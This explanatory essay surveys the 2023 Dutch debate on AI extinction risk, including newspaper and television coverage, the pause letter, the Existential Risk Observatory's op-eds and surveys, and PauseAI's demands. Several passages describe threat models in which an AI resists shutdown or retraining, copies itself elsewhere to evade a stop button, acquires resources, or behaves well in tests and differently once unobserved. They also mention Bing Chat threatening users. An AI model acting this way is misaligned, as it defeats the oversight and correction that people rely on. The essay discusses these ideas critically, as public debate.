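# The Dutch public debate on AI extinction risk in 2023

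## What started the debate, and how did Dutch newspapers and television cover it?

In 2023, whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity became a subject of public debate in Dutch national newspapers, on television, at universities and in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The debate followed the American company OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and two international appeals in the spring of 2023, in which AI researchers and executives warned about where the technology was heading. Dutch television had already covered the topic in December 2014, when the philosopher Jos de Mul discussed Stephen Hawking's doomsday predictions on the programme *Buitenhof*. According to REINS's *Dutch National TV*, he argued that growing dependence on AI was worrying enough without them.

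Early Dutch coverage of ChatGPT had little to do with human extinction. On 16 December 2022 Nieuwsuur (2022), the public broadcasters' evening current affairs programme, demonstrated the chatbot. Asked for the ten most influential philosophers, it listed only Western men. It also said there was no vaccine against the coronavirus. The studio guest, Jelle Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam, had studied language processing by computers for twenty years. He worried about nonsense, fake news and sexist or racist output, not extinction. But he thought that people who called the program a parrot were playing it down, and he complained that researchers had warned of a big wave for years while the subject met with a deafening silence. On 28 December the trade paper Computable (2022) printed a forecast that 2023 would bring at most a few small iterations of the chatbot. The tone changed after OpenAI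 released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023.

### Existential risk, AGI and alignment

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. In the Dutch debate of 2023, the term mostly meant extinction caused by AI. The concern was about systems that might come after ChatGPT, rather than ChatGPT itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend.

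The worry about control starts from the way engineers build these systems. A training procedure, rather than a list of written rules, determines a language model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until the output fits a very large set of examples. As Zuidema told Nieuwsuur's viewers, researchers do not know exactly what then happens inside the model. Developers therefore cannot tell what a system will aim at by inspecting it, and can only test how it behaves.

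A very capable AI system might come out of training with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. For almost any goal, being switched off or retrained would make the system less likely to reach it, so it would have a reason to resist correction. It would also have a reason to acquire money, computing power and spare copies of itself. Engineers can fix such tendencies in a weak system, but a system that plans better than people might behave well during tests and act differently once nobody could stop it. It could harm humans without malice if its goal took no account of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both made versions of this argument in well-known books.

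Each of these steps is disputable. Future systems may not have stable goals of this kind, and developers may catch the problem in weaker versions first. The argument also includes no timeline, which is why so much of the Dutch discussion was about how far away AGI was.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023 and known as the pause letter, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It explicitly did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and if the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside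 auditors, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of large pools of computing power, watermarks to help tell real material from synthetic, and liability for harm.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the writer Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize).

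The letter's text does not contain the word "extinction". The signatories came closest when they asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", alongside questions about propaganda and job losses. The footnotes are just as mixed, citing both Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others criticised language models for dangers unrelated to superintelligence. People could therefore sign the letter because they feared for humanity's survival or because they were irritated with Big Tech.

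On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed at the start. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed again, this time with Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with them, had not signed.

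The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that listing thirty interventions would have diluted the message. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, which presented the sentence as a way to "open up discussion". The brevity left no room for an argument. The statement showed that people at the top of the field took extinction seriously, which was news, but it gave outsiders no way to judge whether they were right. Roose remarked that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how AI would cause disruption on such a scale. He also noted the odd position of executives who were racing to build the technology they warned about.

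### Dutch researchers respond

Few of the prominent signatories of either text were Dutch. In its report on the pause letter, Computable named Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology in Delft; Christoph Weniger, a physicist at the University of Amsterdam; and Jeroen Franse, a machine-learning specialist at the bank ABN Amro. In its report on the extinction statement, it named Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen and Cosimo Della Santina of TU Delft.

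TNO, the Netherlands' large public organisation for applied research, was the first institution to respond. In *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023), published on 31 March, its researchers backed the "urgent call for reflection" and said the signatories wanted the responsible AI that European experts had already proposed. They were doubtful about the pause, writing that it appeared to ignore the geopolitics of an arms race and that this was precisely the time to keep Dutch and European knowledge at the forefront. TNO's chief executive, Tjark Tjin-A-Tsoi, promised to prioritise AI safety research and called on the government to invest in it.

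TNO took the alarm very seriously, but its response left out extinction and described an industry that was out of control. Leon Kester, its AI safety researcher, thought people overestimated AI by imagining that AGI was just around the corner, and underestimated it by overlooking the damage it was already doing to science, education and democracy.

Wim Nuijten, director of the AI institute of Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), had signed the pause letter. He explained why in late April in *AI has the potential to save humanity*, an article in the university magazine Cursor. He did not think GPT-4 could end life on earth, but he thought later versions might, and that nobody knew how far off they were. He had once expected AGI in forty or fifty years, but now thought it "may well be under twenty".

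The European Union's AI regulation, the AI Act, was still under negotiation, and the draft required a stop button. Nuijten objected that an AGI might discover the button and place backups of itself elsewhere, so pressing it would achieve nothing. He said such a system might also decide to end war by shutting down arms factories, or object to how people treat cows and pigs, and from there conclude that the world was better off without people. He put most weight on alignment as a remedy, but did not expect anyone to solve it soon. He added that he had thought carefully about whether to present such a dark picture, and that he hoped everyone would laugh at the letter in thirty years.

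Cursor also presented the views of a second signatory, Daniel Kapitan, a fellow of the same institute as Nuijten, who had signed for other reasons. Kapitan wanted OpenAI to open its models to peer review, whereas Nuijten wanted it to keep the architecture secret, as one would with an easy recipe for nuclear weapons. Kapitan also wanted governments to break up the big technology companies, and he ranked the climate crisis above AI because, he said, AI is in the end "just code and infrastructure that you can switch off".

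Their main disagreement is over that last remark. Kapitan was right about the systems of April 2023, which ran in data centres whose owners could cut the power. Nuijten was talking about a system clever enough to have prepared for being switched off. Neither offered evidence about when AI would get to that point. The timing matters because society can correct its mistakes as it goes along while the off switch works, but alignment has to be solved before it stops working. TU/e's *No one knows for sure where we are now*, which carried the interview on the university's website on 12 May, left out Kapitan's half, so readers there got Nuijten's warning without a colleague putting it in perspective.

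### Television

The talk show *Op1*, on the main Dutch public channel, covered extinction risk from AI on 23 March, a few days before the pause letter made the news. The technology commentator Alexander Klöpping appeared with Alexandra van Huffelen, the government's state secretary for digital affairs. According to *Datapoint* (2023), a Dutch viewer's post on the forum LessWrong, the broadcast included a median estimate of 10 percent for the existential risk from AI. The segment presented the risk as a serious possibility, but at about two and a half minutes it was too short for viewers to understand where the estimate came from. The viewer guessed that some 70 percent of the reactions on Facebook were incoherent and that the rest were half-baked worry and scepticism.

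The longest treatment of AI on Dutch television that can be dated to these months was an episode of the documentary series *VPRO Tegenlicht* about what its makers saw as the hidden side of the boom. A forum user, nnsa (2023), was recommending it in *AI in VPRO tegenlicht* by 7 June, a week after the extinction statement. In VPRO Tegenlicht's *the cost of AI* (2023), the director, Marije Meerman, used AI image tools to give faces to the people Big Tech would prefer "not be seen". The programme's description is about the reality behind Silicon Valley's smokescreen and does not mention extinction. A follow-up on 23 June, VPRO's *Is AI het nieuwe wapen voor de journalistiek* (2023), dealt with how journalists could use AI to hold power to account.

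In July, the internet pioneer Marleen Stikker openly dismissed the idea of AI taking on a life of its own as "Nonsense" on the discussion programme *Het Filosofisch Kwintet*, according to HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023). The current affairs programme *EenVandaag* also published an article on the dangers of tools such as ChatGPT, with the Leiden researchers Max van Duijn and Tom Kouwenhoven. Leiden University's undated notice *Max van Duijn and Tom Kouwenhoven in national media* gives their advice on using chatbots, which is to "develop a critical view" before applying such tools, rather than advice on extinction risk.

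### Newspapers and magazines

On 22 February 2023 the historian Beatrice de Graaf wrote in NRC Handelsblad (2023), one of the Netherlands' leading newspapers, that AI was being sold with far too much optimism and that there was no time left for reflection. Three days later the same paper ran an article by the science journalist Bennie Mols, who asked when AI would start making its own scientific discoveries.

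The pause letter brought darker warnings into the press, but writers often used it to introduce another subject, the dangers of the chatbots people already had. An April op-ed, Het Financieele Dagblad's *'Slimme' technologie maakt ons juist dommer* (2023), opened with the signatories' fear that losing control over chatbots would disrupt society, then turned to the effect of chatbots on people's own abilities. Its headline means "'Smart' technology actually makes us dumber". In the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, on 13 April, Wessel Reijers compared ChatGPT to the sophists, the ancient Greek teachers of persuasion; his article, *De hedendaagse sofist* (2023), is about language, art and originality. The researcher Balázs Bodó told the online magazine De Correspondent that he wanted to press the "red pause button" because of the one-sided data behind AI systems, according to IViR's *Interview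 met Balázs Bodó in De Correspondent over kunstmatige intelligentie*, an undated notice from his institute.

No other Dutch news reports that spring took extinction as plainly at face value as Computable's. Its report on the pause letter described incomprehensible nonhuman minds as a real threat and ended with a link for readers who wanted to sign. Its report on the extinction statement insisted that the signatories were no crackpots but "a considerable part of the 'AI elite'". The paper's enthusiasm led it into errors, such as counting DeepMind's chief executive among those who wanted a pause, when the only DeepMind employees on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories are research scientists. It also opened its second report by asserting that the risk of extinction by AI is of the same order of magnitude as that of nuclear war. The statement contains no such estimate.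 Its signatories asked for the two risks to get comparable priority, and a small chance of a total loss can deserve as much attention as a larger chance of a partial one.

NRC and Het Parool, the Amsterdam daily, gave the subject the most sustained attention. NRC published articles on 3 June, 24 June, 8 July and 26 August, and Het Parool on 27 May and 23 September. Bio Based Press' *The ‘danger’ of AI*, a later summary on a website about the bio-based economy, combines these six articles with a seventh, from NRC on 25 April 2025, and most of the opinions in it cannot be traced to a particular date or newspaper. The summary opens with the claim that hardly anyone had seen computers as a threat to mankind ten years earlier, but that people could now admit to being afraid of AI without looking foolish. By its account, the articles presented extinction as one view among several, and one that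 others firmly rejected.

One of those voices was Bender, the American linguist whose paper the pause letter cites. She regarded AI as automation with a grander name and talk of extinction as salesmanship, and she wanted OpenAI to be legally accountable for ChatGPT's errors, such as medical ones. Her complaint is close to the distraction argument, the objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Her remarks may come from the 2025 article, so they are uncertain evidence of how influential this view was in 2023. The writer at Bio Based Press also plainly shares Bender's view, calling inequality, climate and discrimination the real problems. Someone who feared extinction might have picked other passages from the same seven articles to summarize.

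Mols took the sceptical side in Het Parool, drawing on the American researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. He wrote that before AI could threaten anyone, it would need a basic grasp of time, space and causality, the ability to reason with uncertain information, perception, language, and enough understanding of AI to correct itself. It would then still have to become superintelligent, secure its own energy supply and prevent people from switching it off. Bio Based Press calls this "an unlikely series of events".

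A long list of conditions looks improbable because the reader multiplies their probabilities. That is valid only if the conditions are independent, and Nuijten's stop-button example suggests they are not. A system with the earlier abilities might come to meet the last two conditions by itself, as a means to whatever it was doing. AI has also made progress on the early conditions. Mols (2026) reprints an October 2025 article of his on a blog page headed *Terwijl het Westen zich zorgen maakt over AI*. In it, he described language models as far more than word predictors and noted that two of them had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though he still found them weak on causality and the physical world.

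Mols also wrote the summer's most visible response to the alarm, a pocket book called *Slim, slimmer, slimst* ("Smart, smarter, smartest"). It came out on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, and discusses whether we should fear a takeover by superintelligent AI. Kennislink, a popular science site, praised him on 6 June for debunking "breathless doom stories". The engineering magazine De Ingenieur recommended the book to anyone overwhelmed by negative reports about AI. He discussed it on NPO Radio 1 on 10 June. Within four months of De Graaf's complaint about optimism, reviewers were objecting to gloom instead.

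Other columnists focused on regulation. José van Dijck, a media scholar at Utrecht, wrote in Het Financieele Dagblad on 2 June that the Netherlands should take the lead in regulating AI. On 21 December, she and two colleagues warned in NRC about a proliferation of unregulated applications. Utrecht University lists both articles, and neither headline refers to extinction. De Groene Amsterdammer returned to AI on 30 November with *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, a critical article on the x-risk movement. In it, van Heezik (2023) recalled how mad it would have seemed a year earlier to predict that a British prime minister would speak about extinction by AI.

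De Volkskrant reviewed Mols's book in its weekend edition of 8 and 9 July. It also printed an op-ed supporting a June petition for political control over AI. Trouw ran an article under a headline that began "Think about artificial intelligence". The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, showed that article to survey participants to test whether reading it made them more aware of the risk, according to *Paper Summary*.

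## How did the Existential Risk Observatory campaign, and did it change minds?

When the pause letter appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory had been trying for almost two years to get Dutch newspapers to cover the risk of human extinction. Its founder and director, Otto Barten, trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer. He had worked as a consultant, and had started and sold a company in smart charging for electric cars. Barten posts under his first name on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He announced there, in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (Otto, 2021), that the foundation had started in Amsterdam in May 2021. He later wrote that he had quit his work on the energy transition because he thought raising awareness of AI existential risk should be a major cause.

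He thought most people had never heard of existential risk because most researchers concentrated on research and left communication to others. If more people knew about it, he expected the field to attract more talented people, money and institutes, and a greater variety of them. He also expected officials who already knew of the risk in principle to give it higher priority. By 2023 the organisation had added public support for regulation to these expected benefits.

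Barten knew that some people in the field feared publicity would instead cause panic, depression or passivity, or turn the topic into a party-political fight. His team had looked at social media responses to earlier articles in papers such as The Guardian and The Economist and had seen little of this. That is weak evidence, since people who turn passive after reading an article are unlikely to post about it. He chose newspapers over social media because an op-ed leaves room for a careful message and gains credibility from the paper, while on social media he might have had to be more sensational than he wanted.

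The founders paid for the work themselves at first. In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed a $44,000 grant for general support from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian investor who co-founded Skype. This was among the smaller grants in a round that gave $1,274,000 to Redwood Research, an American AI safety lab. The Observatory later received money from the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations, but Barten described all these amounts as modest and at one point had about five months of funding left. The money behind the existential risk movement drew criticism in 2023, but the strong lobby that van Heezik described in De Groene Amsterdammer was influencing British and American policy.

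### Getting into the newspapers

To get its op-eds printed, the Observatory first set up a website, a board and a legal entity. Barten and his colleagues then formed alliances with academics and hired a freelance publicist with journalism experience, and wrote the op-eds with the academics and the publicist. They wrote to journalists who had shown an interest in the subject, submitted the op-ed, and tried again if necessary.

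The Existential Risk Observatory first aimed to raise the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25 percent by the end of March 2022. By its own count, the national print media had published seven articles on existential risk and AI in 2021 without the Observatory's help. It added two op-eds, one in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and one in Het Parool. The baseline was so low that these two pieces amounted to a 29 percent increase, and the Observatory declared the target met.

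The Observatory also argued that the articles had changed minds. The two newspapers claimed about 1.2 million readers between them, and according to research the Observatory relied on, 15 to 20 percent of people who read an op-ed change their opinion, about half of them lastingly. These figures would imply that 90,000 to 120,000 people lastingly changed their opinion. But this estimate assumes that everyone who reads the newspaper also reads the op-ed, which is certainly false.

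In 2022 the Observatory placed two more op-eds in a large Dutch newspaper, one of them with a co-author from the Future of Life Institute. In them it warned about AGI in particular and asked the Dutch government for inexpensive measures such as extra AI safety research. These are probably the two Trouw articles that the Observatory later used in its survey, although *Paper Summary* lists only their headlines, without authors or dates. One called on readers to think about artificial intelligence "because it is going to determine our future", and the other called for a more ambitious digital agenda in The Hague, given the dangers. The survey took place in December 2022, so both articles must predate the 2023 wave of coverage.

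By about the spring of 2023, Otto Barten credited the Observatory's work with about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers. He thought the op-eds mattered mostly because of who read them. A leading columnist had taken up AI existential risk, and another journalist was planning a major article and had suggested a debate at a leading debate centre. In his experience, people became convinced in person and through others they respected, so the Observatory also held drinks where journalists and opinion leaders could meet people who worked on the subject.

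*Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, published in the American magazine TIME in early 2023, was Barten's best-known article of these months. He wrote it with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They began with Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, which had threatened users and declared its love to them. They then asked what would happen if researchers built AGI. Such a system could do AI research and help build a better system, which could in turn build a better one. To show how a harmless-sounding goal could end badly, they described an AI that has to make a universal vaccine against a virus like the one behind COVID-19. It might work out that the virus mutates in humans, that fewer humans would mean fewer mutations, and so that a vaccine causing infertility would make its job easier.

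A reader on the forum doubted the step about self-improvement, arguing that humans are generally intelligent too, yet lived for hundreds of thousands of years without knowing they had neurons, let alone how to rewire them. Another reader answered that an AI system would know that people had made it with code, and that language models could already write code quite well. This answer seems right, because a system could improve itself by doing the work that human AI researchers do, without understanding every number inside itself. But the answer leaves open how fast the loop of self-improvement would run, and the article gives no estimate.

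Barten and Yampolskiy ended their article with mild proposals. They wanted companies to employ more safety researchers than the roughly 100 then working on the problem, experts to look urgently into regulation, and everyone in a position of responsibility to read Russell and Bostrom. They did not call for a pause, but Barten did later that year in a second TIME article, written with Joep Meindertsma of the protest movement PauseAI.

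### Evenings in Amsterdam and an afternoon in Bletchley

The suggested debate took place at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debate centre in Amsterdam, in early 2023. The announcement mentions Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched that February, and by about spring Barten was listing the sold-out evening among his results. Stuart Russell gave the main talk by video link and answered questions from the audience. A panel of five followed. Two were members of parliament: Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, the largest governing party, and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The other three were Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute; Nandi Robijns, an AI consultant at the Ministry of the Interior; and Tim Bakker, a doctoral student in AI at the University of Amsterdam.

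In a write-up intended as a blueprint for others, the Existential Risk Observatory put the event's budget at under €2,000, most of it for the venue. The greater demand was time, about four weeks of full-time work for two senior people. All 320 seats were free of charge, and all were taken. The event openly aimed to have the experts on stage influence the MPs.

For that reason the organisers invited no sceptic. They thought including one might make it harder to achieve their goals, and that people could already hear the opposing view in plenty of other debates and articles. Several attendees complained afterwards that they would have liked more of a debate, since most of the panel agreed. One forum reader suggested calling the event a discussion instead. The organisers stood by their choice, but granted that prominent sceptics might draw more attention to an event less focused on policy.

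The choice makes sense for a lobbyist, but it makes the evening weaker evidence that the argument convinces politicians, because Rajkowski and Van Raan heard it without the objections they would meet as soon as they repeated it in parliament. The organisers reported that both MPs initiated a follow-up meeting, and that one journalist in the room said AI existential risk "is now suddenly a thing". They also acknowledged that an MP has some fifty issues to deal with, and that these two probably did not yet understand the subject thoroughly. Parliament had passed a motion asking for more research on AI safety and alignment before the evening took place, so the debate cannot have caused it.

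The second evening at Pakhuis de Zwijger took place later in 2023, when PauseAI had already protested in Brussels and London and was preparing a protest in the Netherlands. Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, opened it by video link. Brakel was on the panel again, with Meindertsma and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the liberal party D66 who had recently filed a motion on AI safety research. None of the four announced speakers was a known sceptic. The announcement began by presenting AI's existential risks as fact, whereas the one for the first evening had consisted mostly of questions.

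In the autumn the Observatory took the format to England. On 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it held a public meeting with Conjecture in a 300-place hall just outside the estate. Otto Barten advertised it as a chance for society to take part in a discussion to which the government had invited only 150 people. Russell and Leahy spoke, and the panel included Tallinn, Brakel and a journalist from The Economist. After the summit, Barten discussed its outcome over drinks in The Hague with Risto Uuk, who led research on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute. According to the Observatory's event page, 32 people came to the drinks. The same few people attended most of these events, and several of them worked for organisations that Tallinn helped to found or fund.

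### What the survey measured

Unusually for a campaign group, the Observatory tried to measure whether its method worked. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 adults in the United States and the Netherlands through Prolific, an online panel of paid survey participants. She divided them into ten surveys of 50 people. Each survey used one article or video, and participants answered the same questions before and after reading or watching it.

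Seven of the ten items were in English. They included videos of Elon Musk and of the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from Vox, Salon and The Washington Post. The Dutch items were the two articles from Trouw and a news report in the daily AD about a former Google executive who warned of the dangers of AI.

Georgiadis used two main measures. For the first, participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, in order of likelihood. Someone who moved AI up the list, or added it after leaving it out, counted as more aware. An average of 40 percent of participants did so, ranging from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. For the second, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

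Videos had more effect than articles. Women's views changed more than men's, and the views of people with a bachelor's degree changed more than those of people with other levels of education. Those who became more worried widely favoured government regulation, but support for military involvement in AI development did not grow. *Paper Summary* combines the results for Americans and Dutch people, so it does not show whether the Dutch reacted as strongly as the Americans. Barten told a reader that the full paper also compares the two countries.

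The study shows that people give a higher number just after seeing a warning, but without a control group it cannot show much more. If another 50 people had read an unrelated article, some of them would also have changed their answers the second time. Participants could also easily guess what answer the researcher hoped for, because they were asked about extinction by AI both before and after seeing an article about it. A comparison group that read a sceptical article about AI would have helped to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of raising the topic.

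On the forum, Vasco Grilo also objected to counting anyone whose estimate fell as "no effect", together with those who had not moved. If people answer a difficult question a little differently each time, some estimates will rise and some will fall by chance, so counting only the rises will always show an effect. The average rise of 6.8 points avoids this problem because it includes the falls. But it doesn't show how many people changed their estimates, since 34 people out of 500 going from 0 to 100 percent would produce the same average if nobody else moved. Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's American panel is more educated and more left-wing than the country, with 74 percent having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

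Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasts, since she asked her questions immediately afterwards and did not contact anyone again. The Observatory's claim that about half of the effect persists comes from earlier research by others. Barten has nevertheless relied on it. About four years into the work, the Existential Risk Observatory claimed a lasting conversion rate of 22 percent and about 1.8 million people converted, which would require an audience of about eight million. Barten added that his audience estimates, mostly based on circulation figures, might be too high.

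### From one reader to the public

In April 2023, a second round of surveys tested seven new items, including a TIME article by Barten and Yampolskiy, on 350 Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory reported that this article raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by about 4 points. It and a Fox News article had the smallest effects. A much more alarming TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for two decades, raised the estimate by 11 points.

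Before they had read anything, 6.9 percent of participants in December 2022 named AI among three possible causes of extinction, compared with 12.3 percent in April 2023. The Observatory called this a growth of 178 percent, but the increase was 78 percent. The comparison is also loose, because only the first round recruited Dutch participants. The Observatory attributed the rise to media attention around ChatGPT. That is plausible, and if so, its own op-eds contributed little to the rise.

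Later American survey rounds found awareness of 15 percent and then 24 percent, the second figure reported in the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. For the Netherlands, PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* reports 19 percent from a later Observatory survey. Without a Dutch figure from before the campaign, this does not show how many Dutch people changed their minds in 2023 or who persuaded them.

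The Observatory counts people as aware if they name AI, robots or computers among the three causes of human extinction they consider most likely. This measures agreement with the Observatory more than knowledge of the subject. Bennie Mols, who wrote a book about superintelligence and ended up unworried, would presumably count as unaware. An advantage of the question is that it doesn't mention AI, so people have to make the connection themselves.

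The best evidence on whether agreement leads to action is discouraging for Barten's approach. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans were shown 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

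The researchers accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they want the public to press for rules against it. To explain the ranking, they suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to things they can relate to their own lives, but they did not test these explanations. The ranking also doesn't show how persuasive each theme was, because one of the six had to finish last even if all of them persuaded people. The participants were Americans, and they took part two and a half years after the pause letter. Still, this study properly compared messages with one another, whereas Georgiadis's had no control group. It also asked about a step closer to politics.

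The two findings are compatible, because an article can raise someone's estimate of the chance of extinction from 13 to 20 percent without giving that person a reason to write to an MP. Readers may also need to be shown that regulation could work. In an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, fear and a credible message made people see more risk, but conveying that regulation could work seemed even more important for winning support for it. Barten noted that the dissertation used only one article for each emotion, so something else about those articles might explain the difference. His own first TIME article had plenty about the danger but only a few sentences about what governments could do.

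His approach of working through journalists and members of parliament could succeed with a few well-placed people, while a petition or street protest needs many more who care enough to sign or turn up.

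## What did PauseAI and the June petition demand, and how did the government answer?

Joep Meindertsma, a 31-year-old software entrepreneur from Utrecht, tried both a petition and street protests in 2023. He co-owned a database company and had earlier co-founded Argu, an online platform meant to involve people in political decisions. According to a Politico article that a blogger reposted as *May 24, 2023* (2023), he first became preoccupied with AI risk when he listened to a talk by Nick Bostrom. ChatGPT made this worry urgent for him. In *Safety First*, a WIRED profile, Meaker (2023) reported that he had stopped going to work that spring to spend his time warning people, and quoted him as saying, "I cry every other day."

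He named his protest movement PauseAI, after the pause letter. PauseAI's *About Us* dates its founding in Utrecht to May 2023, but Politico reported on 24 May that he had launched it a month earlier, so late April may be more accurate.

### What PauseAI asks for

The pause letter had asked for six months, but Meindertsma wanted the pause to last until developers could build provably safe AI. It would apply only to training the largest models, so people could keep using existing ones. He considered a system provably safe if its developers could guarantee mathematically, before releasing it or even before training it, that it would not escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

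In the podcast interview *Should we pause AI development*, Greenberg (2024) pressed Meindertsma on this definition. A system that can find errors in software can also find the security holes that hackers look for, so it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee it would be used only for good. Meindertsma conceded the point. He was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system, and he did not know exactly how to define one. But he argued that a pause, unlike superhuman AI, is reversible, and that democratic societies could decide later when to "press play". That is a reasonable argument for stopping when in doubt, but the pause would become a permanent ban if nobody could meet the condition, unless politicians settled for a lower standard. Meindertsma left that standard for experts to work out.

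In the spring of 2023 PauseAI's most immediate demand was an international summit. In a press release for its first protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that governments had to impose a pause because a company that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors. A country that stopped alone would have the same problem, so governments had to meet and agree on the pause together. PauseAI also claimed that half of AI researchers saw a chance of 10 percent or more that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked whether readers would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it those odds of crashing. The comparison makes the estimate look more reliable than it is, because aircraft engineers can draw on test flights and past crashes, while AI researchers had never seen a superhuman system.

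### The case in TIME

In an article for TIME in the summer of 2023, Barten and Meindertsma described how a pause would work. Governments would prohibit the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Regulators cannot test a model before it exists, so they would set a limit on the computation used for training and adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. Only large AI companies and data centres could train such models, which made enforcement realistic.

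The leading labs were in the United States and the United Kingdom, so those two countries could start at short notice. Other countries would join by treaty, which governments could sign at the AI summit Britain was planning for the autumn. Barten and Meindertsma thought it might be unwise to leave China out. In the longer term, governments would ensure that new consumer hardware could not be used for large-scale training, and would monitor all hardware that could be used this way.

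The whole plan depends on this last measure, because if algorithms keep improving, matching GPT-4 will take less and less computation, and eventually it will be within reach of far more people than a few large companies. Barten and Meindertsma called hardware regulation promising and wanted much more research into it, so in 2023 they had a workable plan for the first years of a pause but not for an indefinite one.

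They largely repeated the argument for the danger from Barten's first TIME article, adding a comparison to the animal species that humans drive to extinction as a side effect of growing food. Their attack on alignment, the solution the labs were relying on, was new.

Barten and Meindertsma pointed out that people disagree about the values an AI system should have. Sam Altman may want something quite different from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants, and a superintelligence might carry out the wishes of a handful of chief executives everywhere at once. People have also been bad at foreseeing the side effects of technology, as the climate crisis shows. Developers could not yet make even existing models reliably do what anyone wanted. A model trained on limited data sometimes pursues the wrong goal in real-world use. Engineers usually solve such problems by trial and error, but Barten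 and Meindertsma thought the first error with an uncontrolled superintelligence could be a disaster.

They argued that people would lose a conflict with such a system, just as an opponent would lose a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, whose victory we can predict without knowing his moves. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that we can predict the result only because we have a record of Carlsen's earlier games, and we have no such record of wars between humans and AI. The reader added that the cleverer side can lose if it starts from a bad position, as Stockfish, a strong chess program, would easily lose to the reader if it played without its queen. Another reader answered that an AI system would have the advantage in speed and knowledge. The first reader was right that the analogy proves little, but the objection shows only that the outcome depends partly on how much control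 people have already handed over when the conflict starts, not that people would win.

### Seven people in Brussels

PauseAI held its first protest around noon on 23 May 2023, outside the Microsoft Innovation Center in Brussels. It picked Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Seven people took part. Meindertsma had contacted a journalist, who talked to the protesters about AI safety for half an hour, and Politico then published an article about "the rag-tag group" trying to pause AI. Meindertsma told Greenberg that protests work mainly through such coverage, because it gets people talking about a subject. His method was close to Barten's in this respect, although he reached the newspapers through street protests.

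Van Heezik also dates two other protests to May, one outside OpenAI in San Francisco and one at Google DeepMind in London. By September there had been a protest in Melbourne too, according to Meaker. In November PauseAI protested outside the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. PauseAI had asked for this kind of summit in May, but no pause followed. Turnout figures are scarce. Meindertsma thought the largest protest had drawn perhaps 20 people, and he said journalists hardly covered the later ones.

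The Dutch protest that PauseAI was preparing in 2023 probably took place, but the evidence is thin. In the podcast, Meindertsma listed the Netherlands among the places where the movement had protested, without giving a date or city. Although the episode came out in April 2024, he described the pause letter as about nine months old, so he probably recorded the episode around the turn of the year, which would put the protest in 2023. PauseAI's own list of milestones does not mention the protest.

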